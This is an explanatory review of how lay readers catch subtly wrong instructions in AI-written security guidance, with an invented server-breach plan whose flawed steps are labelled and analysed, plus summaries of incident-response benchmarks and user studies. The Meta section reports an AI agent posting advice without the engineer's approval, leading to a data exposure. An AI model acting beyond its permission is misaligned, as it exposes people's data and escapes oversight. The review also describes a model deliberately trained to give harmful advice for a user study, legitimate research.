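# How non-expert readers detect subtly wrong instructions in AI-generated technical guidance

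## What a subtly wrong instruction is and what catching one requires

People without technical training increasingly follow long AI-written instructions for jobs such as moving a company's files to a new system or responding to a break-in on its computers, and some of those instructions contain mistakes. A *subtly wrong instruction* is a step that seems plausible and has no outward sign of trouble, such as bad grammar or obvious nonsense, but would cause harm or failure if followed. A *non-expert reader* is someone who must use the guidance but lacks the specialist knowledge to write it or to judge it unaided. Researchers have studied how well people find errors in many kinds of text, but no published experiment appears to have given non-experts a full-length AI-written procedure for a security breach with known errors in it. The evidence therefore comes mostly from related tasks, plus a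 few incidents at companies.

### Two incidents in March 2026

In March 2026, Meta and Amazon each acknowledged an incident that happened because an employee followed wrong advice from an AI tool.

The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal communications and an incident report. A software engineer had used an in-house AI agent (a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer) to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Down (2026), in *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, the employee who had asked the question then followed the advice, which gave engineers at the company access to a large amount of company and user data. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A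 rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Clayton pointed out that the agent only answered a question, that a footer marked the answer as automated, and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew they were talking to a bot. Clayton said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". Meta also stressed that a human could have given bad advice.

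The Amazon case is less clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out, access their accounts or see product prices for six hours. Amazon publicly traced one recent incident to wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old internal wiki and an engineer had followed. It did not say which incident, so the advice may have had nothing to do with the six-hour failure. The extent of AI's involvement is also disputed, although Amazon accepts that the engineer acted on the wrong advice. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents and that the reference disappeared before the meeting about them. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved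 AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the real cause was a system that let a user error spread further than it should have.

Accepting wrong AI output is called *overreliance*, and both engineers did it. Their job titles suggest that they were not non-expert readers in the sense above. Neither company's statement quotes the advice, so an outsider cannot judge how subtle the mistake was. Two incidents that reached the news also cannot show how often models write bad steps or how often readers catch them. The Meta case does show that someone with a technical job can over-rely on AI despite a disclaimer and full awareness that they are dealing with a machine.

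Clayton's phrase also combines two different remedies: knowing better, which depends on what the reader already knows, and doing other checks, which depends on where the reader looks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist whom Down interviewed, described the first. An engineer with two years at a company has a sense of which systems touch customers and "what breaks at 2am", but an AI agent has none of this unless somebody puts it in the prompt. A non-expert reader may lack the technical part of this knowledge too, in which case neither the reader nor the agent has it. Whether a check could make up for that depends on the kind of error.

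### Incident response and playbooks

Security breaches are a good case to study because the instructions are long, the reader is in a hurry and some mistakes cannot be undone. *Incident response* is the work of containing, investigating and recovering from a breach. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an incident as any occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or any violation of security policy or law, whether actual or imminent. Many organisations write *playbooks*, sequences of steps for handling one kind of incident. For examples, the NIST guidance refers readers to *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks*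 (2021) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's incident playbook runs from detection and analysis through containment (cutting off the intruder's access) to eradication and recovery (removing what the intruder left behind and restoring normal service), with a checklist of lettered steps for each phase.

Two points in the NIST guidance matter for non-expert readers. First, specialists now share this work with company leaders, lawyers, press officers, human resources staff and the owners of the affected systems. Second, NIST has stopped publishing step-level instructions because, as Nelson and colleagues explain, the details change too often and differ too much between technologies and organisations to fit in a single fixed document. An AI model will supply a specific step, but a reader who wants to know whether it is right will often find that the national standard gives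 only the principle and leaves the step to others.

### The server example

The following case is invented. A firm of forty people keeps its shared files on one server. An intruder has stolen an employee's password, which opens both the server and the firm's online email. The office manager asks an AI model for a response plan and receives a document of several pages. The early pages deal with whom to notify and how the intruder got in, and page 2 gives the period for which the firm's log service keeps its records of who signed in and when: 30 days. Page 6 contains this procedure:

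1. Unplug the server's network cable.
2. Restart the server to stop any malicious program, then save a copy of its memory and its disk for the investigators.
3. Restore the server from the most recent backup.
4. Reset the password of every account that the intruder used.
5. Leave the export of the sign-in logs until the server is back in use. The log service keeps them for 90 days.
6. Install all outstanding updates, then switch on "Block legacy sign-in" in the Access menu.
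7. Reconnect the server and watch it for unusual activity.

Steps 1 and 7 are correct. Each of the others contains a different type of error: wrong order (step 2), wrong object (step 3), omission (step 4), contradiction (step 5) and outdated fact (step 6). An *omission* here is a missing step, warning or condition.

A reader can catch a subtly wrong instruction in four ways. The easiest is to read carefully and compare one part of the document with another. The next easiest is to check a source outside the document. Other errors may require specialist knowledge, or a trial on a real system or a copy of one.

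**Contradiction.** Step 5 is the only one of the five that a reader can catch through attention alone. Someone who remembers the figure on page 2 can see, without knowing anything about logs, that 30 days and 90 days cannot both be right. If the intruder first signed in three weeks ago and 30 days is the true figure, the record of that sign-in disappears in nine days, possibly before the server is back in use. Official guidance cannot settle which figure is right, since Nelson and colleagues leave the retention of incident evidence to each organisation's own policies. But delaying the export is poor advice on either figure, because CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist for attacks that encrypt the victim's files and demand payment, advises responders to preserve evidence of limited retention before it is gone, with Windows security logs as one example.

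**Wrong order.** Restarting a computer clears its working memory, which holds the running programs and open connections that an investigator would want to see. The copy in step 2 would therefore record a freshly started system. CISA warns on its ransomware page that powering a device down loses potential evidence in memory, and reserves the measure for cases in which nobody can disconnect the machine or shut down the network. Step 1 has already disconnected this machine. An office manager could catch the error by looking it up, but would need to read the whole entry, because the same page contains the instruction "Power down devices" and a reader looking for confirmation might stop there. Trying out the steps would not help much, because the server would restart, the copying tool would produce a file, and nothing would look wrong.

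**Wrong object.** Restoring the most recent backup loses the least work, but after a break-in that backup is also the most likely to contain whatever the intruder installed. CISA has responders rebuild affected systems from *clean* backups, and Nelson and colleagues recommend checking every backup for signs of compromise and for file corruption before using it. Anyone who looks this up will see that step 3 lacks a condition, but not which of the firm's backups meets it. That depends on when the intruder got in and what they changed, which takes specialist knowledge to work out. Errors in other steps can make the error in step 3 harder to correct, because working this out also takes evidence, some of which step 2 has just destroyed and step 5 has put at risk.

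**Omission.** Step 4 is accurate, but it should also tell the reader to end all active sessions on those accounts. When a person signs in to an email service, the service stores a kind of pass on the phone or browser that keeps it signed in, often for weeks. On many services, changing the password blocks new sign-ins with the old password but leaves some existing sessions running, so an intruder who is already reading the mail can continue.

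Looking up the instruction can do harm here. CISA's containment steps include changing administrators' passwords, rotating keys and revoking privileged access, and its recovery steps include resetting the passwords of compromised accounts. Neither set includes a step for ending active sessions. The closest advice on the agency's ransomware page is a suggestion to disable single sign-on (one login that opens many services), whose relevance a layperson would hardly recognise. An office manager who compares step 4 with the government's checklist therefore finds a match and becomes more confident in the step. Catching the gap takes specialist knowledge or a test designed for this problem, in which someone signs in on a second device, resets the password, and checks whether the second device is still signed in.

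An instruction may rely on an **outdated fact**. Suppose "Block legacy sign-in" was a real setting in an earlier version of the server's software, but the manufacturer has since removed it and moved its function elsewhere. The office manager can find the error just by trying the step, because the setting is missing from the Access menu, or by checking the manufacturer's current manual. The danger is that someone under pressure may then skip the step or switch on a setting with a similar name, leaving the old sign-in method open.

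Looking up a fact can reveal that it is outdated only if the source is newer than the fact. In the Amazon case, the AI tool drew its advice from an old wiki, and an engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki might well have found support for it. Official documents also become outdated. In the evidence step of its 2021 checklist, CISA directs responders to the second revision of NIST's incident guide. Nelson and colleagues replaced that revision in April 2025 with a text that omits the step-level detail, so a reader who turns to the current edition will not find the guidance the checklist refers to.

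### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

"Catching" an error can mean *noticing* that something in a passage is wrong, *diagnosing* what is wrong and why, or *correcting* it by supplying a step that works. A reader often needs different things for each, even when the error is the same.

| Error | To notice it | To diagnose it | To correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart before the memory copy | Look-up | The same look-up | Attention: reverse the order and drop the needless restart |
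| Most recent backup | Look-up | Look-up, or knowledge of how intruders persist | Specialist knowledge and the findings of the investigation |
| Passwords without sessions | Specialist knowledge, or a trial aimed at the problem | Specialist knowledge | Look-up: the email service's instructions for signing out all devices |
| 90 days against 30 | Attention | Attention | Look-up: the log service's actual setting |
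| Missing menu item | Trial, or look-up in a current manual | Look-up in a current manual | Look-up, and perhaps specialist knowledge to choose the replacement |

A layperson is very unlikely to notice the session error, but it is fairly easy to fix once somebody has pointed it out. The backup error is easier to notice and much harder for a layperson to fix. Non-expert readers often only need to notice an error, as long as they stop and have someone to call. Noticing is not enough when they make the repair alone and get it wrong. For example, a reader who spots the two retention periods might wrongly change page 2 to 90 days, which would make the document consistent and remove the only clue that a careful reader could have found.

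Studies of error-finding mostly report two numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a reader or tool reports, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct passages reported as wrong. Suppose the office manager's document has 40 correct steps and the five wrong ones above. A colleague who reports four of the wrong steps and two of the correct ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A more suspicious colleague reports all five wrong steps and 30 correct ones, for rates of 100% and 75%. The second colleague has the higher detection rate but leaves the office manager with 35 reports to check during a break-in, 30 of them groundless. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. For the same reason, researchers also use *sensitivity* (d′), which measures how well someone tells wrong passages from right ones, separately from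 how readily they report errors.

Both rates depend on how researchers score the answers. A reader might mark step 4 because they think the passwords should come before the backup. That is the right step, but the reason has nothing to do with sessions, so the reader would get credit if researchers count only marks but not if they ask for explanations. Omissions are harder to score because there is no passage to mark and no natural limit to what a text leaves out. For example, CISA's recovery checklist calls for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) on all access methods, but the seven steps never mention it. A reader who reports this omission has either found a sixth error or raised a false alarm, depending on the answer key the researchers wrote beforehand.

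## How wrong steps get into AI-written security guidance

The office manager's plan is invented, but real models make the same kinds of error, and the way they write explains why the results look plausible. A language model writes a procedure in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Which continuations are likely depends on the model's training text and on anything the prompt or a connected tool supplies. If the right step depends on a fact that appears in none of these, such as the date of the firm's last clean backup, the model may ask for the date or point out that it is missing. It may also write the step that usually appears at that point in such documents, which is to restore the most recent backup. That step reads well because it is the usual one, and nothing in its wording shows that a fact was missing.

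### Missing facts about the local system

Security staff report this problem from their own work. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The interviewees came from 17 organisations, had all used language models, and were interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026. One manager's model "kept flagging our nightly backup jobs as suspicious". Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the company's backup schedule. The manager worried about the consequences if such a false alarm led to action, such as isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner's domain.

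An engineer who used a model to write detection rules found that it lacked knowledge of the products involved and mixed things up. An analyst who tried using models to sort alerts found the output too generic for customers' systems. The analyst also warned that acting on wrong output could mean failing to contain an incident and leaving the attackers active in the network.

About half of the interviewees blamed such errors more on missing context than on the model. Thurner and colleagues caution that the interviewees are experts on security, not language models, and may have the cause wrong. Interviews also cannot show how often the errors happen. Still, the explanation is hard to dispute in the backup case, since no model could work out a company's schedule from general knowledge, and an office manager may not realise they need to provide it. Some interviewees said only experts can reliably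 spot errors in a model's output, which conflicts with the common view that these tools help junior staff most.

### Old and conflicting sources

Giving the model documents helps only if they are correct. In the Amazon case, the tool drew its advice from an old wiki. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, distinguishes output that contradicts facts from output that departs from the text supplied to the model. An answer that accurately repeats an outdated wiki page makes only the first kind of error.

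*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) and *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) both point out that playbooks are hard to keep current because they rely on experts to configure them. Both also repeat a common criticism that the steps are too generic for non-experts to interpret and carry out. A model that draws on playbooks can reproduce outdated or overly generic steps.

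The records of a single incident may also disagree with each other, because analysts write down hypotheses as they work, some of which turn out to be wrong. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested how well a model could summarise such records. They took 50 real incidents from Google's files for 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, everything in each file except the final summary, and instructed it to write a new summary of two or three sentences in plain language and to stick to facts. Eighteen Google security analysts took part between July and December 2024, 12 of whom had ten or more years of experience.

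In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the incident file and then compared the AI summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the AI summary in the other 83 (39%). They complained of factual errors in the AI summary in 89 comparisons (42%), but in the human summary in only 9 (4%). They also complained of missing details in the AI summary in 73 comparisons (35%), and in 62% of those involving malware incidents. However, they judged the AI summary more complete than the human one in 87 comparisons (41%).

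These rates apply to whole summaries, not single statements. Strictly, they are shares of comparisons, because several analysts judged each summary and an error counted only if an analyst mentioned it when explaining their choice. The summaries were also very short. The AI drafts in the next experiment had a median length of 349 characters, which leaves far less room for mistakes than a plan of several pages.

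Many of the errors were subtle. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it could run, when its first stage had run. Another gave the incident's internal codename as the malware's name, and a third stated that a project's owner was improving security, which the file did not mention. The first error could easily affect a response, because a reader who believes that nothing ran has no reason to look for what the malware left behind. Kramer and colleagues did not trace individual errors to contradictory notes, so these remain only a possible cause. Missing facts are a less likely cause, since they chose this task partly because the file contains everything a summary needs.

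In the second experiment, which tested assisted writing, analysts produced 142 summaries, 67 from a blank page and 75 by editing an AI draft. They corrected factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%) and rated the amount of correction as "somewhat" or more in 33 (44%). The median edit changed 27% of the text. Two analysts who had not taken part before then compared the 75 edited summaries with the originals from 2022 and 2023. They preferred the assisted version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17, and rated the two about equal in the other 17.

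This is a good result for AI drafts that an expert edits. However, the comparison was with summaries from ordinary working days, not with the 67 that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment, so some of the advantage may come from the extra care people take in a study. The final comparison also measured preference, not how many errors survived the editing. More importantly for non-expert readers, these were summaries rather than instructions, and experts read them with the incident file open. An office manager with a response plan lacks that experience and usually has no file to check the plan against.

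### Invented commands and misleading ones

Some wrong commands are easy to notice because typing them usually produces an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests a checker for typed commands on four such types of error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a nonexistent long option, and a nonexistent short option. The researchers planted these errors themselves, so the results do not measure how often models make them.

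Invented names are a bigger problem. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) measured how often Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant running Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), gets the address wrong when a user asks it to download a software project by name. In 500 runs covering ten projects, the assistant produced a well-formed address 287 times, and 235 of those addresses (82%) were made up. This rate is for single commands and may be much lower for better-known projects.

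The same option can mean different things in different security tools. In *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark of commands for such tools, -d can stand for a domain or a destination address, and -f for a file or a format. A model that uses an option as it works in a different, more familiar tool may therefore write a command that runs without an error message but does something unintended.

In the clearest example from incident response, a model recommended a real command that works as designed but could not do the task. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IRCopilot*, tested five models on 12 practice machines, most of them from simulated break-ins on training platforms, and divided the work into 130 sub-tasks. A human expert carried out each model's instructions without adding any judgement, much as a trusting office manager would. On one Windows machine, the task was to find accounts that the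 intruder had hidden. The model advised running "net user" and looking for suspicious names. That command lists accounts but leaves out hidden ones, so a reader would see nothing odd and conclude that no accounts were hidden. As with the memory copy in the server example, the result looks normal. Lin and colleagues recommend checking the Windows registry or using a different command.

The models made a similar error with the same machine. To find out when the intruder had read a stored key, they suggested searching the Windows log for events 4656 and 4663, which record file access in general, rather than event 5058, which records operations on key files specifically. That search could return many entries without including the right one.

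Several of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed also said that general-purpose models often write incorrect queries for their log-search systems, although some found that tools built into those systems worked well. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports failed queries among the complaints in 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners from December 2022 to September 2025. Of the posts that judged the tools' reliability, 55 were negative and 3 were positive. The posters reported their own job titles, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to post.

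Wrong commands are not the most common cause of failure, however. The five models in the *IRCopilot* tests failed 174 sub-tasks between them, and Lin and colleagues assigned one cause to each:

| Cause | All five models | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 74 | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong command | 30 | 11 | 1 |
| Key information ignored | 24 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong guidance | 20 | 8 | 4 |
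| Result misread | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Earlier context lost | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 174 | 54 | 17 |

In one example of a wrong strategy, the task was to find a "flag" on a Linux machine. A flag is a piece of text that proves the exercise has been solved. The model planned to search the whole system for the word "flag", but the flag might not be in a file with that name, or in a file at all. Lin and colleagues recommend working through the traces step by step instead, starting with the history of typed commands.

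Between GPT-4 and o1, wrong commands almost disappeared, while wrong strategies fell by a bit more than half. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds for newer models, the remaining errors will tend to be harder for non-expert readers to catch. They can sometimes test a command by running it, but it is much harder to test whether it was the right thing to do at that point.

### Earlier findings lost in a long task

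A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a long investigation may produce more than that. The model can also fail to use details that are still inside the window. Lin and colleagues built IRCopilot, a system that divides the work among several model sessions and keeps a running list of tasks and results. With it, GPT-4o completed 128 of the 130 sub-tasks, up from 94. When they removed the planning component, which maintains the list, the system completed only 55, fewer than GPT-4o by itself. Keeping a record of findings therefore seems to help a lot, though part of the drop must be because the other components wait for the planner's instructions.

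*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incident scenarios with 229 questions in total. Each model worked without human help, ran security tools itself, and received condensed versions of long outputs. Without the condensing, GPT-4o exceeded its context limit in 11 of the 25 scenarios and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. GPT-5, whose context window is about three times as large, never did, so exceeding the limit is mostly a problem with older models.

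Larger context windows do not stop an early mistake from spoiling later work. For example, if a model failed to extract a malicious PDF from recorded network traffic, it could not answer later questions about that PDF. Jajodia and colleagues list this dependency first among the causes of failure for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ahead of wrong commands. A response plan could go wrong in the same way. If the model gets the date of the first intrusion wrong, it may pick an infected backup as clean. Every later step will then be consistent with that choice, so a reader who looks for contradictions will find none.

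### Rates for single steps and for whole jobs

In both benchmarks, the share of individual steps a model got right differs greatly from the share of jobs it completed without any failure.

| Test | Model (release year) | Single steps right | Whole jobs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 58.5% | 1 of 12 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 65.4% | 1 of 12 |
| | GPT-4o (2024) | 72.3% | 3 of 12 |
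| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 83.1% | 5 of 12 |
| | o1 (2024) | 86.9% | 5 of 12 |
| Jajodia and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 57.9% | 3 of 25 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 71.0% | 4 of 25 |
| | GPT-5 (2025) | 80.7% | 5 of 25 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 81.7% | 8 of 25 |

A "step" is a sub-task in the first test and a question in the second. The second test's percentage is an average over scenarios. Lin and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best performer, but in their results o1 scored higher on sub-tasks and tied with it on whole machines. Neither test measures the share of wrong steps in a finished written plan. The models could see the result of each command before choosing the next, which isn't possible when writing a plan in advance.

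The newest models tested in either paper date from 2025. Models in late 2026 are considerably more capable, so their error rates on these tasks are probably lower, but there is no good basis for estimating how much lower. Memorised solutions may have inflated some scores, since many of the exercises have published answers. The effect does not seem large for GPT-5, which answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four exercises that appeared after its training data ended.

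The gap between the two rates is partly arithmetic. If a job has *n* steps and each is independently right with probability *p*, the probability that all of them are right is *p*ⁿ. Jajodia and colleagues' scenarios have about nine questions each, so at 81.7% per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should solve about 16% of the scenarios, or four of 25. It solved eight. Clustered errors could explain the difference, with one early mistake spoiling several answers in the same scenario, but so could differences in difficulty between scenarios.

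The same calculation suggests caution about long plans even with much better models. At 99% accuracy per step, more than a third of 45-step plans would contain at least one wrong step, again assuming that errors are independent. If errors cluster, fewer plans would go wrong, but those that did would tend to have several errors each. A model can also judge single cases very well and still fail at long jobs. When Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 100 alerts and asked whether each was a real threat or a false alarm, it was right about 98 of them.

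In the incident scenarios, the newer models gave fewer wrong answers, but wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. GPT-4o abandoned 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly. GPT-5 abandoned 0.4% and answered 14.9% wrongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 1.6% and answered 11.5% wrongly. Nearly all the remaining failures happened because the model used up its allowed number of turns. Wrong answers were 42% of GPT-4o's failures, 77% of GPT-5's and 63% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When a model abandons a question, the reader can at least see that something is missing, and the newer models abandon questions much less often.

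## What readers without specialist knowledge catch and miss

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that measures how often lay readers notice wrong steps in full-length AI-written security procedures. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* describes an evaluation of AI answers to 900 end-user security questions, in which experts found inaccurate steps and outdated guidance, among other problems. This is evidence about the advice lay readers receive, but because experts did the grading, it doesn't show whether lay readers would have spotted the mistakes. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot experiment on how people respond to AI and human security advice, but it uses short dilemmas, such as a suspicious email, rather than full procedures.

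### Acting on bad security advice

The closest experiment comes from Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They recruited 15 people who knew Windows but did not work in security, and told them they were trying out a new security chatbot. Each participant set up a work-from-home laptop in five tasks. For the first three, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice with plausible reasons. They varied the order of the tasks, so about six people received bad advice on each topic.

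By one count in the paper, participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks. By another, eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would make at least 20 tasks. Lit and colleagues do not explain the difference, but on either count people followed the bad advice more than half the time. Their trust in the chatbot depended heavily on the topic (two of the 30 ratings are missing):

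| Task | Bad advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several programs at the same time | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

The numbers are very small, but the order makes sense. Anyone can picture a stranger using an unlocked laptop. Few people know what a port is, and a second antivirus program sounds like extra protection, although two running at once can interfere with each other. One participant who distrusted the antivirus advice had previously learned to run only one, and that piece of relevant knowledge was enough.

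Distrust did not always stop people from following the chatbot's advice. Five participants gave the chatbot a low rating and ignored its advice, but four gave it a very low rating and followed it. Their doubts did not help these four much, because they had nobody to call. One had never configured a firewall and had nothing else to go on. Another opened both ports on the chatbot's instructions, then wrote that they would not trust a chatbot to help the average person set up a computer securely.

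Lit and colleagues also found that people judged the advice partly by whether the directions for carrying it out were correct. Participants trusted the chatbot less when it sent them to the wrong part of the settings and more when it sent them to the right part, even if the setting was one they should have left alone. One participant's trust went up after the chatbot advised turning off the screen lock, apparently because it correctly described where to do so. The chatbot that was supposed to give good advice sometimes made mistakes too, such as approving the use of two antivirus programs if one ran only manual scans. None of the participants who received that advice questioned it.

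In the server example, the missing menu item in step 6 would then bother the office manager more than the restart in step 2, which destroys evidence without any visible sign. Accurate menu directions could even make a plan's wrong steps seem more credible.

The experiment may overstate how often people would follow bad advice in ordinary life. Participants had no internet access to look anything up, and every task description told them to finish on the basis of the chatbot's advice. But much of the bad advice was cruder than a subtly wrong instruction, and a reader who accepts a four-letter password is unlikely to object to a missing step about active sessions. Participants also read short chat replies, and errors may be easier or harder to see in a long document.

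### Getting help from an AI that is sometimes wrong

The AI in that experiment was deliberately wrong, whereas real assistants are right most of the time. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested non-experts with ordinary models that made ordinary mistakes. Thirty-four people judged whether emails were phishing, with help from Llama 2 7B (2023) on half of them. A second group of 24 judged whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion, with help from GPT-4 on half. The paper's total of 58 participants counts a few people twice because they took part in both tasks.

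The term "non-expert" fits both groups only loosely. The phishing group included administrators and humanities graduates, but 22 of the 34 had doctorates. Everyone in the intrusion group was studying or researching cybersecurity, although none worked as a security analyst or had hands-on experience with the task.

| Task | Who judged | Attacks found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Readers alone | 91% | 73% |
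| | Readers with AI | 94% | 77% |
| | AI alone | 100% | 60% |
| Intrusion | Readers alone | 59% | 73% |
| | Readers with AI | 75% | 78% |
| | AI alone | 50% | 100% |

The gain on phishing is small and the gain on intrusions is larger, but everyone in the intrusion group worked alone first and then with the AI, so some of their gain may come from practice. Each person also judged only six emails or four traffic samples, so these percentages could easily have been several points higher or lower.

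When readers started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they changed their minds in 28 cases and kept the wrong answer in 14. In eight cases, three with emails and five with network traffic, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. There were few chances for this to happen, because only 9% of the AI's responses about emails and 13% of those about traffic were incorrect. The counts leave out the most useful figure, which is how often readers kept a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one. Readers were more likely to go along with the AI when its wording was confident.

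Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, found a similar mix of benefit and harm. They ran two focus groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity. One group of 11 worked without a language model, and the other group of 10 used any model they liked. Both groups did the same two easy, two medium and two hard tasks, on subjects from phishing to defence strategy.

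The students with AI did better on most of the easier questions. The largest gap was on a legitimate message, which 88% of the students with AI recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of those working alone. On a question about how to contain a phishing attack, 70–80% of the AI-supported answers included specific containment actions, investigation and repair, while the unaided students mostly just identified who was affected.

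The advantage was less consistent on the hard tasks. When asked to match defences to threats, students with AI often assigned redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies) to attacks that exploit unknown flaws, where it helps little, and less often to attacks that knock a service offline, where it helps a lot. Pekaric and colleagues describe some of the AI-supported answers as technically plausible but wrong for the context, which is close to the definition of a subtly wrong instruction. However, they planted no errors, and some students answered some questions without the AI, so it is hard to tell how many of these mistakes came from a model.

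According to the same paper, how well people recover from stress, rather than their expertise, might explain who benefits from AI. Students answered a six-question survey about how well they recover from stress, and in the AI group their scores correlated very strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.86). This result deserves little weight because the group had only ten people, their survey scores were nearly identical, and the correlation on the hard tasks was weak and not statistically significant (*r* = 0.26).

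### Looking for flaws after a warning

The participants in these experiments were not asked to look for errors. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether people do much better when they have a clear warning and some incentive to look. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had professional experience in programming or data science.

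The participants read AI answers to eight business questions about a fictional television company, such as what causes sudden peaks in sales. The AI, Llama 3.1 70B (2024), wrote and ran code for each answer. Participants saw only a plain-language account of its methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code. Each answer had at least one flaw known to the researchers. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and some are hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three who performed best received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

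Even so, they caught none of the flaws consistently. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. The misses are instructive because many of the flaws required no technical knowledge:

- One question asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed.
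- In explaining the sales peaks, the AI ignored holidays and seasons. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing.
- Asked to maximise sales, the AI considered only values within the company's past range, so it never looked at spending more on advertising than before. Nobody objected.

Participants were better at spotting mistakes in what the AI had done than at spotting what it had left out. When the task was to add new variables that might predict sales, for example, nobody named the ones the researchers thought were missing. Some also raised false alarms. One wanted the AI to use more data for testing a model than for training it, which is usually a bad idea. Virk and Liu give no false alarm rate.

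In a second survey, 18 people from the same kinds of jobs read answers laid out as separate steps. In half the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives. The layout made the pricing mistake much easier to see. Eight of nine readers caught it with steps alone, but only four of nine did when alternatives were listed too. On four of the other tasks, readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are too small to conclude much about which format is better, and neither format made detection reliable.

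Virk and Liu think the difficulty is applying what one knows to an unfamiliar technical setting. This fits the holiday example, since the participants surely knew that sales rise before holidays. The office manager may have the same difficulty with step 4. They probably know that colleagues' phones stay signed in to email for weeks. That fact exposes the omission, but they would have to think of it while reading a line about passwords.

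### Eight planted defects

None of these experiments makes it easy to compare types of error. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) made this easier in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* by planting a fixed set of defects and counting how many readers raised each one. Their 20 participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company, five of each. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-rated data-science skills and experience. The novices probably know more about data than, for example, an office manager knows about servers.

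Participants had 30 minutes, without AI, to review two documents presented as an AI agent's work. They edited a plan for a data analysis and wrote a critique of a finished notebook, a document that combines text, code and results. Both documents were about which employees use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether using it is associated with more or fewer hours of meetings and email. The instructions were to judge whether the work was good, and they did not mention planted defects.

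| Planted defect | Caught in the plan | Caught in the notebook | Caught in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never used Copilot dropped from the data | 12 | 5 | 14 of 20 |
| Only one measure of use considered | 9 | 8 | 12 of 20 |
| Employees compared by department but not by seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 of 20 |
| Bar chart of correlations as the main picture for managers | 4 | 4 | 8 of 20 |
| Any correlation above 0.3 treated as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 of 20 |
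| Chart scale that makes near-zero correlations look large | not present | 3 | 3 of 20 |
| Text that does not match what the code does | not present | 0 | 0 of 20 |
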